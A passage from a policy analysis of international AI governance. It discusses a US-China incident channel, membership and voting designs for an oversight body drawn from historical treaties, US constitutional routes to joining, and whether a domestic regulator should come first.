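The incident channel is the most useful of these steps because officials could use it in an emergency. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for avoiding accidents between their ships and aircraft at sea. Both were written agreements, and the 1972 one required regular meetings to review it.

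China and the United States have less experience of this kind, and some of it is bad. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under President Biden. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would need written rules on what counts as an incident, who answers and how quickly. It would also need American companies to report incidents to their own government first, which no federal law clearly requires.

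#### Rejecting the UN but dealing with a rival

The United States can oppose UN governance and still make a deal with China without contradicting itself. In direct talks, each side can refuse any term it dislikes. If a UN body decided by majority, countries that had given up nothing could outvote both of them. A bilateral deal also lets the United States ask for something in return, such as Chinese limits on the release of dangerous models. The two governments can keep technical details secret, and either can leave if the other cheats.

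China has similar reasons to talk directly to Washington while praising the UN. The bilateral talks concern what its main competitor does, and the UN lets China address countries that want access to AI.

A private deal could leave everyone else exposed, but it can also lead to a wider agreement. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union prepared identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other countries then negotiated changes, including a commitment to pursue disarmament. These negotiations took less than a year, partly because the superpowers had already settled their main differences.

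### Who should belong?

An agreement could include every UN member, only the states that host frontier developers, or a small group that others join later.

| Membership | Speed | Legitimacy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All UN members | Slow, since many governments negotiate the text | High, because every country has a voice | Nearly complete on paper, but poor if the United States or China refuses |
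| States with frontier developers | Potentially fast | Low among countries left out | Most frontier training today, less as it spreads |
| Small coalition, open to others | Fast at first | Depends on how fair the entry rules are | Poor until a leading AI power joins |

OpenAI's May 2026 idea belongs mostly in the second row. The company supported a US-led global body that would include China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The body would set safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses.

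Including China is the plan's main strength, because a body without China could not reassure American companies that their Chinese rivals were following the same rules. The plan's main weakness is American leadership, since a Chinese government that objects to "digital hegemony" would probably not join an organisation whose rules the United States could set alone. The White House doesn't want the body either. OpenAI could make its proposal more acceptable to Beijing by suggesting two equal chairs, but Washington would then be less likely to accept it.

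Britain will try the G20 first. Ed Miliband told the Security Council that he wanted a single set of global standards for safe AI development. The African Union's seat in the G20 gives 55 countries at least an indirect voice. But because the group works by consensus, Britain is more likely to get agreement on how to report incidents than on a limit on training.

#### What smaller states want

Countries without frontier developers want AI technology as well as protection from it. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on the supply of chips and minerals for AI. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the Shanghai conference that no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence". Liberia's ambassador told the Security Council in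 September that hesitation now could lead to catastrophe later. Emmanuel Macron wants every region to have its own computing power and to be able to audit the models it uses.

Kazakhstan's choice suggests that countries need not divide neatly into American and Chinese camps. It also means that a long membership list is weak evidence of support for strict rules, since a government may join mainly to get chips or training.

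The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a good precedent for starting small. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it during the Cold War. The treaty bans military activity in Antarctica and lets each of the twelve inspect any of the others' stations at any time. Nearly sixty countries have now joined, but newcomers can take full part in decisions only if they do substantial research there.

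That rule kept the group effective but annoyed the countries outside it. In 1983 Malaysia raised Antarctica at the UN General Assembly, complaining that a few countries were running a continent that belonged to everyone. An AI group would probably face the same complaint sooner, because AI affects people in every country, while almost nobody lives in Antarctica. The Antarctic group's founders also gave up very little, because no one was making money from the continent.

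If the host states negotiate first, they could reduce other states' resentment by publishing a date by which those states can join. Warnings about incidents should go to every UN member from the start.

### How could the votes be divided?

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) compares the usual voting systems. It is a self-described rough note, but the trade-off is well known. States readily join organisations that require unanimity, because nobody can outvote them, but these organisations struggle to make decisions. Organisations that use majority voting can act quickly, but powerful states may refuse to join. Weighted voting, which gives some members more votes, attracts powerful states but puts off the others. In one dataset of 266 organisations, about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes.

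Suppose an AI body gave the United States 60 of its 100 votes, China 20, and all other countries a combined 20. These numbers are invented.

- If a decision needs more than 50 votes, the United States can make it alone.
- If it needs 70, the United States needs China or at least half of the other members' votes, and China cannot block a decision by itself.
- If it needs 85, the United States and China each have a veto, and the other members can also block a decision if they vote together.

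The International Monetary Fund already requires an 85% majority for some major decisions, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block one alone. For AI, a high threshold would reassure the United States and China but make it hard to tighten a limit as training became more efficient.

Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, had a more flexible voting rule. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without European support. An AI body could also lower its threshold after a fixed time, so that one objection could delay an urgent safety measure but not block it permanently. China would be unlikely to accept a version that gave only the United States this advantage.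 The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and started its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, divides part of its council into groups with different interests, such as countries that invest most in mining and countries that export the same minerals. When the council votes on a substantive decision, two-thirds must approve it and no group may have a majority against it. An AI body could require separate majorities of host states and other members. If the only hosts were the United States and China, each would have a veto, but they couldn't impose a deal between them on the other members.

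Different decisions can have different voting rules. A majority of all members could choose the form for incident reports, since that choice doesn't affect anyone's security very much. Separate majorities would suit testing standards. A limit on training would probably need the consent of every country whose developers it restricted, because otherwise at least one of those countries would refuse to join.

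### How could the United States legally join?

The Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree, or 67 if all 100 vote. Democrats are likely to have no more than 56 seats in January, so they would need at least 11 Republicans. Even after the Senate agrees, the president can decide not to ratify.

Concessions from other countries don't guarantee Senate approval. The lack of weighted voting only partly explains the American absence from the Seabed Authority, which Forethought attributes to it. In 1994 governments changed the rules to meet American objections and guaranteed the United States a council seat if it joined. President Bill Clinton signed the new agreement and asked for the Senate's consent, but the full Senate has never voted on it.

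The Senate can also attach conditions when it approves a treaty. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions, one of which prevents inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. Congress later allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If senators demanded similar exceptions in an AI treaty, China would probably want them too, and inspections would become much less useful.

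A second route is an agreement that both chambers of Congress approve by passing a law. The North American Free Trade Agreement took this route in 1993 and got 61 votes in the Senate, too few for a treaty. Congress also used this route in 1972 to approve a temporary freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers. An AI agreement would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, unless Congress first created a special procedure like the one for trade deals. The law could also create the domestic powers needed to carry out the agreement, so this route suits rules on private developers.

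A president can also sign an executive agreement, using powers the Constitution or existing laws already give the office. An executive agreement is quick and would be enough for an incident channel. But it can't by itself give officials new power over companies, and a federal arms control law requires a treaty or legislation before the government limits American armaments in a militarily significant way. That requirement could apply to a deal on military AI.

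The next president can usually withdraw from an executive agreement. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Trump left it in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. China might give up little in exchange for a promise that could end with the next election. A treaty is somewhat more secure politically, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties too, and the courts have never clearly settled when a president needs Congress's permission to do so.

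All three routes require a president who wants the agreement. Congress could in theory pass domestic AI rules over a veto, but it cannot negotiate with China or ratify a treaty by itself. Unless Trump changes his mind, the United States is unlikely to join an oversight body with real authority before January 2029.

### Does a domestic regulator have to come first?

A government can't reliably promise that its companies will obey a rule unless it has the legal power to enforce the rule and officials who can check whether companies are obeying it. China already requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with its internet regulator before release, although the system mostly concerns political content. The argument for building a regulator first therefore applies more to the United States.

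Domestic rules can also help a country win an international agreement. The United States banned most aerosol sprays that used ozone-damaging chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. American manufacturers later had a reason to support international limits, because they feared stricter rules at home would let foreign competitors sell products that they could not. A US regulator could give AI companies a similar reason to support a treaty.

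The argument against waiting for domestic rules before negotiating is that companies and senators may reject strict rules unless China accepts them too. The United States would also have less to offer in negotiations if it had already limited its own developers. And an international agreement can push Congress to act. The United States joined the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, and Congress passed the law to carry it out in October 1998. But inspectors could not begin visiting American chemical plants until 2000, and a three-year delay would be far more serious for AI.

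Governments can negotiate before the United States has a regulator, but an agreement that limits developers shouldn't take effect until it has one. Congress could impose ordinary safety duties now and write stricter limits that apply only if the president certifies that China has accepted comparable ones. American companies would not have to slow down alone, and Chinese negotiators could see in advance what the United States would do if they agreed. But a president who opposed the limits could decline to certify. Congress could reduce that risk by letting an independent technical body publish its own finding, which would not bind the president but would make a refusal harder to defend.
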